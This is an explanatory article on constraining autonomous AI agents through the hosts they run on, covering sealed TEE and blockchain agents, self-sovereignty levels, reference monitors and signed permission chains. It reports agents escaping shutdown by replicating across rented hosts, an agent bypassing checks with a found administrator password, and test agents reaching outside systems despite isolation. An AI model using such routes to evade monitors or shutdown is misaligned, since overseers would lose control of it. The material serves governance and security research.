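# Constraints on autonomous AI agents built into the systems that host them: cryptographic verification, resource limits and mandatory transparency interfaces

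## Why constrain the host instead of the operator

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents write and run code, trade, post on social media and pay for services. Each action takes effect on a system outside the model, such as a cloud server, an operating system, a blockchain, a sealed processor or a service that signs the agent's payments. That system is the agent's hosting substrate, or host. A protocol-level constraint is a rule built into the host. The host blocks any requested action that breaks the rule, regardless of the agent's goal.

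Most AI rules set requirements for a person or company, usually the developer or operator. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, observe that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards body NIST and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI all assume that such a party exists and that pressure on it will change how the system behaves. For agents where this assumption fails, they propose building the rules into the host instead.

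### Two agents with the same model

An agent has five parts that matter here. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input into output. The harness is the software around the model: standing instructions, a list of permitted tools, a memory, safety filters, and the loop that feeds the result of each action back into the model. The agent also needs keys (passwords and the cryptographic keys that sign payments), money to pay for computing, and a host to run on. Hu and Rong think the harness affects a deployed agent's behavior more than the model does, and point out that anyone can rework an open-source harness into a quite different agent within hours.

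Who can stop an agent depends on who controls these parts. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study based on interviews with thirteen people who work on decentralised agents, describes the ordinary arrangement, in which a company runs an agent in its cloud account. Each step of the agent's loop calls a model over the internet. The owner pays for these calls and can stop the agent at any moment. The model's provider can halt it at once by banning the account, and the cloud provider can shut down the server. A court that wants the agent stopped can therefore send an order to at least three parties.

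Someone can replace these parts one by one. They can choose an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can run a copy and no provider can ban the account. They can move the program and its keys into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that prevents the machine's owner from reading or altering the program's memory. A program inside a TEE can generate its own keys, which no human ever sees, and can prove to outsiders which software it is through a procedure called remote attestation. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites the case of the agent tee_hee_he, whose credentials for its X account and cryptocurrency wallet were generated and confined in this way inside an Intel processor. Its makers added a timed release that let people recover the credentials later, but no developer could act as the agent during the run.

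The money goes onto a blockchain, a ledger that many computers jointly keep and check. Whoever holds the key to a wallet on the ledger can spend what is in it without identifying themselves to a bank. Blockchains such as Ethereum also store and run programs called smart contracts, which all the validating computers execute identically. Once a smart contract is in place, nobody, including its author, can alter or remove it unless the author wrote that power into the code.

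Compute markets such as Akash and io.net use software to match people who own processors with people who want to rent them, and to collect payment. These markets are permissionless, meaning anyone can join without approval or proof of identity. They are known in the literature as decentralised physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN. One of them, Phala Network, offers machines with trusted execution environments (TEEs), so a machine's owner earns rent from a program they cannot inspect.

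The sealed agent needs all of these because each covers a weakness of the others. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a university-led research group on cryptocurrencies, compares such systems by three classic security properties. Blockchains are good at integrity (the program ran as written) and availability (it stays up), but by themselves they keep nothing secret. TEEs provide secrecy and integrity but not availability, since the machine's owner can still switch it off. A blockchain also cannot run a large model itself, as one developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues remarked. So the agent keeps its funds on the blockchain and its secrets in a TEE, and it survives the loss of any one machine only if it can rent another and transfer its keys and memory.

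An earlier paper, *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), calls the resulting resistance to interference "infrastructural hardness" and treats it as a property of where the agent runs. The same program is easy to stop on a company's cloud but hard to stop in a TEE on rented machines, however capable the model is. Hardness also comes in degrees. A manager at a financial software firm told Hu and colleagues that in practice neither the models nor the logic linking them is on the blockchain, and that the agents mostly interact on centralised platforms. Another interviewee, who had built an agent that runs wholly inside a TEE, described a key-management system in which one key holder, a group of them or a vote can authorise updates, so a builder can choose to leave an off switch in such an agent.

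### The two failures

According to Hu and Rong, a rule addressed to a person needs four things to work: someone identifiable, conduct that others can observe, an authority with jurisdiction, and a person who can change what the system does by obeying. With the sealed agent, all four may be missing. Its deployer may have used a pseudonym or no name at all, the TEE hides the agent's workings even from the machine's administrator, and the machines may be spread across a dozen countries. Even if the police find the deployer, he may be unable to change what the agent does.

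Hu and Rong sort these troubles into two failures. In the *accountability gap*, no identifiable person could answer for the system. They distinguish this from the older philosophical problem of "responsibility gaps", in which some engineer or operator is always present and the question is whether that person deserves the blame. In the *incapacitation gap*, an identified person exists but cannot alter or stop the system. Their example is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools and redistributes cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The contracts kept running, although sanctions sharply reduced the traffic through them.

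Either gap can occur without the other. An anonymous agent on a server that its provider could switch off has only the accountability gap, while Tornado Cash has only the incapacitation gap, since everyone knew whom to prosecute. Some legal scholars have proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that humans own and AI systems operate, so that an agent's victims would have somebody to sue. Hu and Rong accept that this would help with the accountability gap. It would do nothing about the incapacitation gap, because fining the shareholders does not halt a program that they cannot reach, and the owners would pay for conduct they cannot control.

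The argument for constraining the host is strongest when the agent is fully sealed, and it weakens as agents become less sealed. For example, investigators can sometimes trace a pseudonym on a public ledger to a person. Hu and Rong reply that the argument does not depend on fully sealed agents being common, because an agent on an ordinary cloud can move to infrastructure that is harder for the authorities to reach once they take an interest in it, and the cost of moving is falling.

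### Rules in the host

Hu and Rong start by comparing their proposal to the median barrier on a motorway. A speed limit or a ban on crossing the centre line works only on drivers who know the rule and care about the penalty. The barrier stops a car from crossing even if the driver is drunk, asleep or unable to read the signs. Hu and Rong want similar constraints to act on agents at the point of execution, when the host decides whether to carry out a requested action. These constraints would work without anyone first having to find the operator, and even if the operator could not control the agent.

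Hu and Rong name three kinds of constraint. Under a *cryptographic verification requirement*, the host acts only on requests that carry a valid mathematical proof, for instance of who is asking or which software produced the request. *Resource usage limits* cap what an agent can consume, such as computing time, memory or money. A *mandatory transparency interface* is a fixed channel through which the agent must disclose its identity, state or actions to those entitled to see them, or be refused service. These descriptions are fuller than the paper's, which mentions the three only as examples, in half a sentence. Hu and Rong are writing ethics and political theory, and they illustrate it with two draft Ethereum standards that they stress are neither mature nor widely deployed. How to build each constraint is a question for computer security, which has long experience with similar versions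 of all three on ordinary servers.

European data protection law already obliges companies to build privacy into their products, and the EU AI Act requires some systems to pass an assessment before anyone deploys them. Hu and Rong argue that such laws still rely on a person to build the safeguard, and that they fail where there is no such person. Their own scheme has some of the same difficulty, because someone has to put the rule into the host. That responsibility falls to chip makers, the maintainers of blockchains and the bodies that certify hardware. Hu and Rong consider this an improvement because these parties are few and identifiable. But it also gives them a good deal of power, and the paper's greatest concern about the scheme is who authorised them to use it.

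Constraints on the host also share the barrier's weaknesses. The barrier protects only the road it stands on, so a driver who dislikes it can take another. Agents can likewise move to another host, which Hu and Rong call enforcement migration. The barrier also can't stop a driver from doing harm in his own lane, just as a host that checks signatures and spending limits will let through a fraudulent payment if the signature is valid and the amount is within the limit.

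### How close existing agents come

The standard example of an agent beyond anyone's control is Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of Phala Network. Its agents run in TEEs on Phala's machines. Each agent starts by issuing its own cryptocurrency token, and trading in that token pays for its computing. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that an agent may produce two offspring once the total value of its tokens reaches a threshold, then set at 500,000, while agents that do badly die out. Offspring differ randomly from their parent, for example in how often they post and how their instructions are worded. Hu and Rong count five generations and state that even the original deployers cannot look inside the agents, seize their funds or stop them from running.

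That strong claim rests largely on the pair's own earlier study of the system. People are also more involved in the system than the description suggests. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* reports that holders of the parent's tokens vote on the offspring's characteristics and purpose, and people fund the agents by buying tokens. If those buyers lose interest, the agents can no longer pay their rent.

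Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024, is better known and much easier to stop. Hu and colleagues credit it with running its own account on Twitter (now X) and obtaining $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its followers then launched a token, GOAT, which reached a peak valuation of $1 billion. But *Sovereign Agents*, by Hu and Rong, notes that X could have suspended the account at any time. The Bitcoin was also a gift from an admirer rather than earnings. Ayrey considered placing the agent's assets in a charitable trust with a board of trustees, which suggests he still had considerable say over them.

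*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful measure. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources for its own operation and needs no continuing human participation, and it sets out four levels leading to full self-sovereignty.

At level 1 the agent uses tools competently, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power. The sponsor can easily stop the agent by ending the process or revoking the credentials.

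An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and at least breaks even. This means E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over a period such as a week, and C is its total spending in that period on running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. However much money it has, such an agent can still depend on a single host that can shut it down.

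A level 3 agent removes that dependence by copying itself. It rents new machines, transfers its keys and memory, and continues running there. The agent now persists as a lineage of copies, which survives as long as new copies start up faster than hosts take them down. If hosts remove ten copies a day and the agent can pay for twelve new ones, the lineage grows.

At level 4, the agent also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules or it loses a source of income, and it tests each change before adopting it.

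Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They class Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial attempts with limited ability to adapt. They also observe that most such systems depend on one source of income, usually the sale of joke tokens, and that a platform could end that income by changing its policy. They still call a fully self-sovereign agent a near-term possibility.

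Much of the distance lies in the break-even condition. As evidence that agents cannot yet earn enough to cover their costs, Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. That figure is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best rate at 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, says the rise took place between October 2025 and July 2026. Clark gives the first published result, 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that result covered only 218 of the projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished.

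An agent that succeeds at 15.8% of freelance projects might earn slightly more than it spends on computing, or much less. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the average price of a project as about $633 and the median as $200. The agent would therefore earn about $100 per attempt if the projects it completed were of average price, and about $32 if they were of median price. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and most projects were meant to finish below that ceiling. An agent that took only the jobs it does well would do better than these averages. However, Scale Labs leaves out all work that requires dealing with clients directly, and an agent that lived by freelancing would have to find and keep clients. Newer models have not settled whether an agent could support itself this way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra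 at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

An agent built without an off switch could also be stopped through the model it runs on. The models with the highest scores on the index run on the servers of companies that sell access to them. If an agent relied on one of these models to earn its income, the provider could cut it off, or a government could order the provider to do so, as the interrupted test of Fable 5 showed. To avoid this dependence, the agent would have to support itself on what it could earn using an open-weight model.

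Allen and colleagues judge that the meaningful integration of AI and cryptocurrency technology is still at a very early stage. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among its dangers but leave open which of these dangers are realistic. Qu and colleagues are more worried, because a few agents that are hard to shut down could do disproportionate damage, as early computer viruses did. Their advice, similar to Hu and Rong's, is to shape the environment in which agents operate, for example by watching for unusual automated server rentals, making fully automated participation more expensive, or requiring proof of a human being at sensitive points. A single host's refusal is enough against a level 2 agent, but a level 3 lineage would carry on elsewhere unless enough other hosts also refused it.

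## How a host checks an action before carrying it out, and which rules it can enforce

An AI model produces only text. When an agent deletes a server or makes a payment, its harness turns the model's output into a request in a fixed format and sends it to a host. Under a protocol-level constraint, the host first compares the request with a rule and with stored information, such as a record of earlier requests. It then executes the request, refuses it, or holds it until someone approves.

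### From request to effect

Suppose an agent that manages a company's cloud account concludes that a server is no longer in use and asks the cloud provider to terminate it. The provider normally checks which account sent the request and whether that account has permission to terminate servers. If it does, the provider terminates the server, even if half the company's website depends on it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) argues that this check assumes a sensible caller, whereas an agent can send a well-formed command that is dangerous in the circumstances.

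One proposed design gives high-stakes commands a longer check. The agent submits a proposal, and the host adds how much traffic the affected server handles, what depends on it, who owns it and whether it has a protection tag. The host then applies the policies on destructive actions and rates the risk. Several independent evaluators examine the resulting record and vote to approve or reject the proposal, or abstain. Some are programs that check policies or simulate the effect, and a human can join them for exceptional cases. Depending on the votes, the host approves, rejects or escalates the proposal.

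If the host approves, it issues a credential that permits only this action on this server within a set period. It may also check the traffic again just before execution, since the server could have come back into use after the vote. The host records every proposal, including rejected ones.

He and Yu want several evaluators because each can fail in a different way. A policy checker may apply the written rule correctly but rely on an out-of-date map of the system, while a human who understands the purpose of the request may overlook a malformed field. All of the evaluators depend on the host intercepting the request, and He and Yu assume that it does. If the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and logs in with it, it can bypass the host and act without the evaluators' review.

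### Where the check sits on five hosts

Quite different systems follow the same sequence of request, check and effect. The kernel in the table below is the core of an operating system and controls the machine's files, memory and network connections. The control plane is the part of a cloud provider's system that receives commands to create, change or delete resources.

| Host | What the agent requests | Where the check sits | What information the check can use |
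|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | To open a file or send data | At the system call, where a program hands control to the kernel | The program's identity, the file or network address, the raw data |
| Cloud control plane | To start, change or delete a server | Between the provider's public interface and its machines | The account, the command, the state of the customer's systems |
| Blockchain virtual machine | To transfer funds or call a smart contract | In the contract's code, which every validating computer runs | The transaction and the data on the ledger |
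| TEE runtime | To use a key or exchange data with the outside | In software sealed inside the TEE with the agent | The agent's requests before encryption |
| Payment-signing service | A signature on a payment | Before the service applies its key | The amount, the recipient, earlier payments |

*Access Control Fundamentals* explains that an operating system checks the system calls programs use to reach files and network connections. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* pointed out in 2000 that these checks add little overhead, because the hardware already interrupts the program and passes control to the kernel at each call. Checking every machine instruction would add far more.

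The kernel can catch many kinds of action, but it has little information about what they mean. It receives data, usually encrypted, bound for some network address, so a payment looks much the same as a request for the weather. A signing service has the amount and recipient of a payment, but it covers only payments made with its own key. A rule such as "send nothing over the network after reading the customer file" therefore belongs in the kernel, and a spending limit belongs in the signing service.

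On a blockchain, a smart contract can refuse an action very reliably. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, emphasises that execution is deterministic, so all the validating computers reach the same result. An intruder who switches off the check on one of them achieves nothing. However, the contract can use only what is on the ledger, so someone has to record any fact about the outside world there. It also has no built-in way to hold a request, because a transaction either takes effect or fails. If the designers want a person to approve large payments, they have to write a contract that stores the request and waits for a second transaction. Nobody can reverse a final transaction, even if it was approved by mistake.

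Alqithami describes a blockchain key as a bearer asset, like cash. A signing service can therefore constrain an agent only if the agent has no copy of the key. An agent that generated its own key inside a TEE, as tee_hee_he did, can sign without asking anyone.

When an agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the machine's owner cannot read its data, so any rule about the content of its requests has to be enforced inside the TEE. Whoever assembles the software that runs there decides whether to include such a rule, and outsiders need remote attestation to find out whether it is there.

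### The reference monitor

The standard account of a trustworthy check comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered what a malicious user could do if allowed to write and run programs on such a machine. Operating systems ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and so much of that code had unrestricted access to memory that one flaw could give the user control of the whole system.

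Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that compares every access a program attempts with a list of what its user may do. It checks the kind of access as well, so a user may have permission to read a file but not to change it. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must always be invoked. No program may have a route around it, and this applies to the operating system's own programs too.
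- It must be tamper-proof, so that no program or person can alter it to let a forbidden access through.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, exhaustively if necessary, and so establish that it is correct.

Agents make all three harder to achieve. It is difficult to ensure that the check is always invoked, because an agent with a command line, a web browser and a few passwords can produce the same effect in many ways. A filter on the agent's payment tool doesn't stop it from making the payment through the bank's website. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached outside systems in July 2026 despite their intended isolation, so anyone who claims that a host intercepts every action has to demonstrate it.

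The main reason to put a constraint in the host, when the harness could also hold it, is to keep the agent from tampering with it. An agent that can edit files on its own machine may be able to edit the file that contains its spending limit. If the limit is in a signing service on another machine, the agent can only send requests to that service.

The size requirement counts against the more ambitious checks. A person can read and test a few dozen lines of code that add up payments, but nobody can do the same with a large AI model that judges whether a request is reasonable. Anderson worried about "trap doors", hidden weaknesses that a programmer plants in a system and later triggers with a particular string of characters. An AI checker could have a similar weakness that nobody planted, if some wording reliably gets requests approved.

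### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Even a monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements could not enforce every rule. Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's actions one at a time and halt the program if its next action would break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most protections in operating systems work like this. Such a monitor has information only about the program's past actions and its next one, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

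Let σ be a run of the program, meaning the sequence of its actions, and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the rule. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- A violation is permanent. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
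- A violation shows up after finitely many actions. If P(σ) is false, there is some number i such that P(σ[..i]) is false, where σ[..i] means the first i actions of σ.

Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*. They state that some bad thing never happens, where "bad" means only that the rule forbids it. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens. The monitor can never conclude that the program has broken such a rule, because the program could still do the required thing later.

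Some important secrecy rules fail the condition that each run can be judged by itself. Whether a message reveals a password depends on whether the message would have been different if the password had been different, but a monitor observes only the actual run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after the program has read the password file, but this also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a host could enforce every safety property by refusing every request, but it would then be useless.

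A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a breach would be definite and permanent, but halting the program cannot prevent the breach, since time keeps passing. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

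### Monitors that change what a program does

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) distinguishes four types. A truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all three.

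Ligatti and colleagues also set two conditions for enforcing a rule properly. *Soundness* requires that everything observable from outside the system obey the rule. *Transparency* requires that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it, so a host that refuses everything is sound but not transparent.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. The method resembles a database transaction. The monitor holds back the program's actions while signalling to the program that they have succeeded, then releases them all once the sequence obeys the rule.

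A monitor that can hold back actions can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. It holds back every action until the program performs the audit, then lets the whole sequence through. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, and the rule is still obeyed because it only requires an audit from programs that do something.

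A monitor that holds back actions can enforce a rule on a program that runs forever only if a compliant run keeps returning to points at which everything so far obeys the rule. At each of those points, the monitor can release what it has held back. Ligatti and colleagues call such a rule an *infinite renewal property*, meaning that an endless run obeys the rule if and only if infinitely many of its initial segments obey it.

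The method also assumes that the monitor can convincingly simulate an action without carrying it out. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example where it can't. If a program needs the reply to a message before it can continue, the monitor has to send the message and can no longer suppress it. The same problem arises when an agent buys something from a stranger who will not deliver until the money arrives. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

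### Three rules for an agent that makes payments

The owner of an agent that buys supplies and deals with customers might want it to obey three rules: never pay more than 100 a day, eventually report every payment, and never deceive a customer.

The daily limit of 100 is a safety property. The host stores one number, s, the amount the agent has paid that day. When the agent requests a payment of x, the host executes it only if s + x ≤ 100, and then replaces s with s + x. Suppose the agent has paid 40 and 35, so s is 75. The host refuses a request for 30, which would bring the total to 105, but executes a request for 20, which brings s to 95. At midnight the host resets s to zero.

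The host can decide from the stored total and the new request, without predicting anything. Basin et al. (2012) likewise classify access rules that depend on past actions as enforceable by a monitor. However, the host can limit only the payments that pass through it. If the agent has a second wallet with another service, the agent can spend 200 in all even though each service enforces its limit of 100.

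The reporting rule is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce it. An agent that has paid but not yet reported can still comply by sending the report. If the monitor halts the agent before then, the report will never arrive.

An edit automaton can hold back each payment until the report arrives, but it cannot enforce the rule if the agent can make a new payment before reporting the last one. Suppose the agent makes payment 1, then payment 2, reports payment 1, makes payment 3, reports payment 2, and continues this way forever. It obeys the rule because it reports every payment. But from the first payment onwards, at least one payment is always outstanding, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release everything. Ligatti and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. The monitor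 can enforce that rule if there is only one resource, but not if there are several.

The owner can replace the reporting rule with a stricter one that is a safety property. For example, the host could refuse a new payment until the agent has reported the last one. This leaves at most one payment unreported, but it delays some agents that would have reported everything anyway. Or the host could write the report itself before executing the payment, as log-before-execute systems do. This works well for the amount, time and recipient, which the host already has. If the report must also give the agent's reason for paying, the host can require a reason but cannot check whether it is true. A one-hour deadline for reporting would not help, because the hour passes even if the host halts the agent.

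A host cannot reliably enforce "Never deceive a customer", because it has no reliable test for deception. The rule forbids something, so the host could block a deceptive message before it went out if it could recognise one. But suppose the agent writes, "This is the last one in stock." The request to send that sentence is the same whether or not it is true. Whether it deceives anyone also depends on what the agent has been told and what the customer takes it to mean. Ligatti and colleagues list several situations in which monitors fail, including rules that depend on facts outside the program's actions and hidden from the monitor.

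The owner can still prevent some deception. A host connected to the stock database could block false claims about stock, and a fixed template could stop the agent from misstating prices. To catch other kinds of deception, the host could use another AI model to score each message and block any that scored above a set limit. The host could enforce that limit exactly, but not a ban on deception, because it would let through lies the model missed and block some honest messages. An agent allowed to try again could also reword a lie until it passed.

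Even for much simpler rules, the formal version can differ from what people mean. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, so a formal rule against sending messages after reading a file must cover them all. The daily limit lets an agent pay 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after. If the owner meant the limit to apply to any 24-hour period, the host needs to store the time of each payment as well as the total.

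### Are protocol rules inviolable?

Hu and Rong describe protocol rules as "self-enforcing and inviolable" because an action that breaks one fails to execute. Their example is a smart contract that holds a customer's payment in escrow and releases it only after an evaluator has attested to the work.

A smart contract can enforce the rule "release no money without a signed attestation" because the rule is a safety property and everything the contract needs to check is on the ledger. If the code is correct, no agent can get the money out of the contract without the attestation, whatever its goals and however capable it is, whereas fines and prison sentences can't guarantee compliance.

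But the blockchain enforces only the rule written in the code. The customer wanted to pay only for good work, but the contract checks only for the attestation. If the evaluator is careless or takes a bribe, the contract releases the money for bad work without breaking that rule. The code may also differ from what its programmers intended, and the blockchain carries out a faulty contract as reliably as a correct one. Alqithami attributes billions of dollars in irreversible losses to flaws in smart contracts and errors in execution.

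Hu and Rong acknowledge that protocol rules bind only the agents that enter the protocol. Entering it once does not satisfy Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, because an agent may use the escrow contract for one job and take direct payment outside the protocol for the next.

"Inviolable" also describes prohibitions much better than duties. Schneider describes a rule under which a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the customer may still get nothing, because the seller can stop acting altogether. A host could likewise refuse all of an agent's other requests until the agent paid a refund it owed. This would work only if the agent responded to pressure, and Hu and Rong turned to constraints in the host to avoid depending on that. To guarantee the refund, the host would have to take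 the money in advance and pay it out itself.

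## Proving who is acting and what they are allowed to do

A host cannot apply a spending limit until it knows whose payment it is handling. Identical orders for €35 may be legitimate from one agent and fraudulent from another. Requiring cryptographic verification is meant to let the host tell which agent sent each order.

Many online services rely on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets users authorise an application to act on their accounts. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, objects that OAuth identifies the application but not the agent running inside it. If an application runs fifty agents and one misbehaves, the logs show only the application, and withdrawing the application's access stops all fifty. In April 2026 Sharif also surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. Of these,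 99.4% had no cryptographic identity check, no signed messages and no protection against someone resending old messages.

### What a signature establishes

A digital signature scheme gives each party two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. A program computes a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature fits the message. If someone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails, and no one knows a practical way to produce a fitting signature without the private key.

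A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this exact message, but not that the message is new. An eavesdropper could record a signed order and send it again. To prevent this, the signer includes the time and a single-use number called a nonce in each message, and the host rejects any message whose nonce it has already accepted.

### A chain of permissions

Suppose a company's purchasing agent, A, delegates paper orders to another agent, B. The company is the *principal*, the party the agents act for. The host is a payment service, which received the company's public key when the company opened its account. The company signs Permission 1 for A, and A signs a narrower Permission 2 for B.

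| Term | Permission 1 | Permission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The company | Agent A |
| Holder | A's public key | B's public key |
| Actions | Request quotes, pay for orders | Pay for orders |
| Suppliers | Northway, Pell | Northway |
| Limit per order | €100 | €40 |
| Expiry | 31 October | 10 October |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

On 8 October, B signs a request to pay Northway €35 for paper and sends it with both permissions. The host then takes these steps:

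1. It checks the signature on Permission 1 with the company's public key.
2. It takes A's public key from Permission 1 and uses it to check the signature on Permission 2. It then takes B's public key from Permission 2 and checks the signature on the request.
3. It compares the two permissions term by term. Permission 2 must be at least as strict as Permission 1 throughout, and must allow fewer further delegations.
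4. It compares the request with Permission 2. The amount is below €40, the supplier is Northway, the permission has not expired and the nonce is new.
5. It looks for both permissions on a revocation list, which contains the permissions that their signers have cancelled.

Everything is in order, so the host makes the payment. It would refuse each of the following attempts.

| Attempt | Reason for refusal |
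|---|---|
| B changes the limit in Permission 2 from €40 to €90 | A's signature no longer fits the text |
| A signs a permission for B with a limit of €150 | The signature is valid, but A's own limit is €100 |
| B requests a payment of €60 | The chain is valid, but B's limit is €40 |
| An outsider copies both permissions and signs a request with another key | The signature does not fit B's public key |
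| An outsider resends B's request for €35 | The host has already accepted that nonce |
| B signs a permission for a third agent | Permission 2 allows no further delegation |
| B sends a new order after the company has revoked Permission 1 | Permission 2 depends on Permission 1, so it fails too |

Under the narrowing rule in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026), an agent may take an action only if the agent or person above it may take that action too. Larsson relies on the authority that issues permissions to reject any that break the rule. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) has the host check the rule again at every request, which also catches an agent that signs an excessive permission itself.

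A host can check an agent's requests against numbers and lists, but not against purposes. Larsson's sample permission for an agent that handles invoices lists three allowed tools and two forbidden ones, caps invoices at €50,000, requires approval above €10,000 and expires after three months. A host can check all of these terms. Larsson also forbids an agent to reason about subjects outside its assigned field, but no host could verify compliance from the agent's requests.

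Narrowing each permission also doesn't limit total spending. Agent A could sign permissions for ten agents, each with a limit of €100 per order, and every one would be valid. To cap their combined spending, the host has to add up all payments that depend on Permission 1.

### Stolen keys and slow revocation

Anyone who copies B's private key can sign as B, and the host cannot tell the difference. Suppose a thief copies the key at 9:00, the company notices and revokes it at 13:00, and the host downloads a new revocation list once an hour. The thief may have until almost 14:00 to use the key. The host could shorten that time by checking the list online at every request, but if the list became unreachable, the host would have to either refuse honest agents or accept permissions that might have been revoked.

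*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) replaces revocation with permissions that expire quickly, according to the technology site TechStackups. If B's permission lasts five minutes, the company can stop B by declining to renew it. This does not help until the company discovers the theft, because a thief with the key may also be able to renew the permission.

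A thief who has B's key can order from Northway, up to €40 at a time, while one who has the company's key can sign new permissions for anything the account allows. In the security analysis, Zhou allows for compromised agents but assumes that the people and organisations at the top of the chain are never compromised.

### Keys that identify no one

The example works because the host already knew which company held the key at the top of the chain. An agent that generates its own key can produce equally valid signatures, but Sharif points out that the party checking them has no basis for trusting the agent's claims. The host can tell when the same key signs more than one request, so it can keep a record of how the key is used, but it can't tell from this who is responsible. A public registry such as ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, can list the agent, but the entry may not be traceable to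 a person. One party can also generate many keys and pose as many different agents.

A host could require every chain to start with an identified person or company. On that host, the rule would largely close both gaps that Hu and Rong describe, because someone would be answerable for the agent and could cancel its permission. But it would exclude agents that have no principal, which are the ones that prompted their proposal, and the host would no longer be permissionless. The rule also could not prevent someone from taking a fee to sign for an agent they know nothing about.

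### Tying a permission to the agent's tools

Agents can also change after they receive a permission. In Zhou's example, an agent is certified to write and test code, and later installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary certificate, which ties a name to a key, stays valid even though the agent can now do much more.

Zhou's remedy is to put a hash of the agent's tools in the certificate. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. This one is computed from a list of every tool with its version, permissions and a hash of its code. At each request, the host recomputes the hash from the current list and refuses access if it differs from the one in the certificate. The agent that installed the browser would be refused until a person or organisation approved a new certificate. New messages in a conversation do not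 affect the hash, so the agent can keep working without constant reapproval.

Zhou tested the design, together with a tamper-evident log, on five agents that used Claude models to carry out research and write it up. In seven staged attacks, Zhou added a tool, altered a tool's code, swapped the model, delegated without a valid certificate, delegated too deeply, tampered with the log and replaced an agent's output. The system detected all seven: the certificate checks caught five, the log caught one, and rerunning the model caught the replaced output. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks. Checking a certificate chain took about 97 microseconds, and all the safeguards together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

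The overhead figures are encouraging for ordinary hosts. The detection rate is weaker evidence, because Zhou designed each attack to break a rule that the system checks. An attacker would look for changes that don't alter the hash. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier can change the code without changing the hash. If an agent's approved tools include a command line, the hash stays the same whatever program the agent runs from it. The host also needs a reliable source for the list of tools, because a compromised agent that supplied the list itself could leave out the browser.

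Zhou offers a version for companies that don't want to show their agents' full tool lists to other firms. The agent proves that its certificate is valid and meets certain conditions without revealing the rest. Checking this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the ordinary check.

### Permission for one action at a time

An agent can make a dangerous request that its permission covers, even if its set of tools hasn't changed. He and Yu's design, described earlier, guards against this with a vote by evaluators and a credential that covers only one action. The evaluators judge a record that He and Yu call a "Justification Proof", which is a structured file rather than a mathematical proof.

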